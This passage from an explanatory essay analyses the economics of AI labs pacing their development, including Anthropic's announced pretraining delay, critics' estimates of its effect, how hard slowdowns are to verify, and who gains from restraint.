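The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival races also loses ground. If a is 50 percent a year, b is 25 percent and safety advances at half of racing speed, the limits are 12.5 and 25 percent a year. If safety advances at 80 percent of racing speed, they fall to 5 and 10 percent. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, and also reduces the danger directly.

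In the first of these examples, even a hazard of 10 percent a year isn't enough to make the firms pace themselves. They count only their own lost profits, so they may race even though the harm to everyone else would be enormous.

In the middle range, two firms that start level at the edge of what is safe can keep pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. This threat is weaker when a firm can hide its best systems. Suppose rivals see a system only when its owner deploys it, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. If firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, the longest delay that still allows pacing in the example is:

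| Hazard per year | Longest delay between building and deploying |
|---|---|
| 13 percent | 12 weeks |
| 15 percent | 14 months |
| 20 percent | Four and a half years |
| 25 percent or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside AI companies could shorten this delay. The White House Accord calls for such evaluators but does not limit companies' speed. It might still support pacing if the evaluators told rivals how far each company had got. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so each firm would also need to expect the others to hold back.

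*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* considers only two firms and assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do. A real slowdown might free up staff and computing power for safety research, which would make pacing more attractive. But the slowdown might also fail because a third competitor ignored it.

### What one company can do alone

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a common slowdown.

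In November 2026, Anthropic took a small step by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

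The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström considers the 14-day promise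 hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

Such steps could still matter as signals. In the example of two distrustful firms, suppose each takes a year to notice that the other has stopped. If a public act of restraint raised one firm's belief that its rival would stop from 8 to 12 percent, stopping first would become worthwhile. But a signal is convincing only if a company that intended to keep racing wouldn't send it. If a six-week delay really sets progress back by two or three days, such a company could easily accept it. Moving more than 100 people away from improving capabilities is probably more convincing, because it is a bigger sacrifice and harder to reverse quickly.

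A leader that tries restraint may also lose little if the attempt fails. In one example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival has not slowed down. It ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The loss would be larger if a short lead were enough to win a lasting monopoly.

Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last.

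Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar point about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. Gan's common rule would make slowdowns predictable, since it binds every laboratory to the same pace.

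### Limits that are hard to check

According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell how much freedom a company gives its AI systems, since logged approvals may be a formality.

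Some limits are easier to check than others. An online exchange can record how quickly each carrier's AI system accepts a haulage job, and can make all the carriers wait. A limit on computing power can be checked against records of chips and electricity, though a company might disguise what it uses the chips for. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power companies use for AI research over rules that depend on judging whether a model is safe enough.

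The roads authority could check a random sample of claims in each bid and exclude any bidder whose claims are false, instead of inspecting the firms' review. Firms would then gain by catching errors, whether they used people or software.

### Who gains from restraint

An agreement that stops rivals from wasting money also makes them richer, which is a reason to ask who writes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

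Rules that impose high fixed costs can reduce the number of firms that compete. In the earlier example of free entry with R = 1 and a prize of 100, five firms competed when entry cost 4, and none made a profit. If a licence and compulsory audits raised that cost to 12, only two firms would enter, and each would make a profit of 13. The contest would no longer use up the whole prize, but buyers would have two suppliers to choose from instead of five.

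A cap on effort can favour the weaker firm. In Che and Gale's example, a cap of 20 reduces the stronger firm's profit from 50 to 30 and raises the weaker firm's from 0 to 5. Established firms may therefore prefer expensive audits to strict limits on what they can do. A regulator could reduce the advantage that audits give them by paying for small firms' audits.

### When restraint loses more than it saves

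Restraint also gives up benefits when the effort it limits is useful. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, including cures for disease, or leave authoritarian powers to build it.

The two insurers whose AI agents find new customers face a smaller version of this problem. Without a limit, they spend $225 million together and keep $75 million. If a rule limits each insurer's spending to $50 million, they keep $100 million, the most they can earn together. But if the limit is $5 million each, they find so few customers that they keep only $53 million. Any limit below $12.5 million each leaves the insurers worse off than no limit, and people who would have bought insurance lose too.
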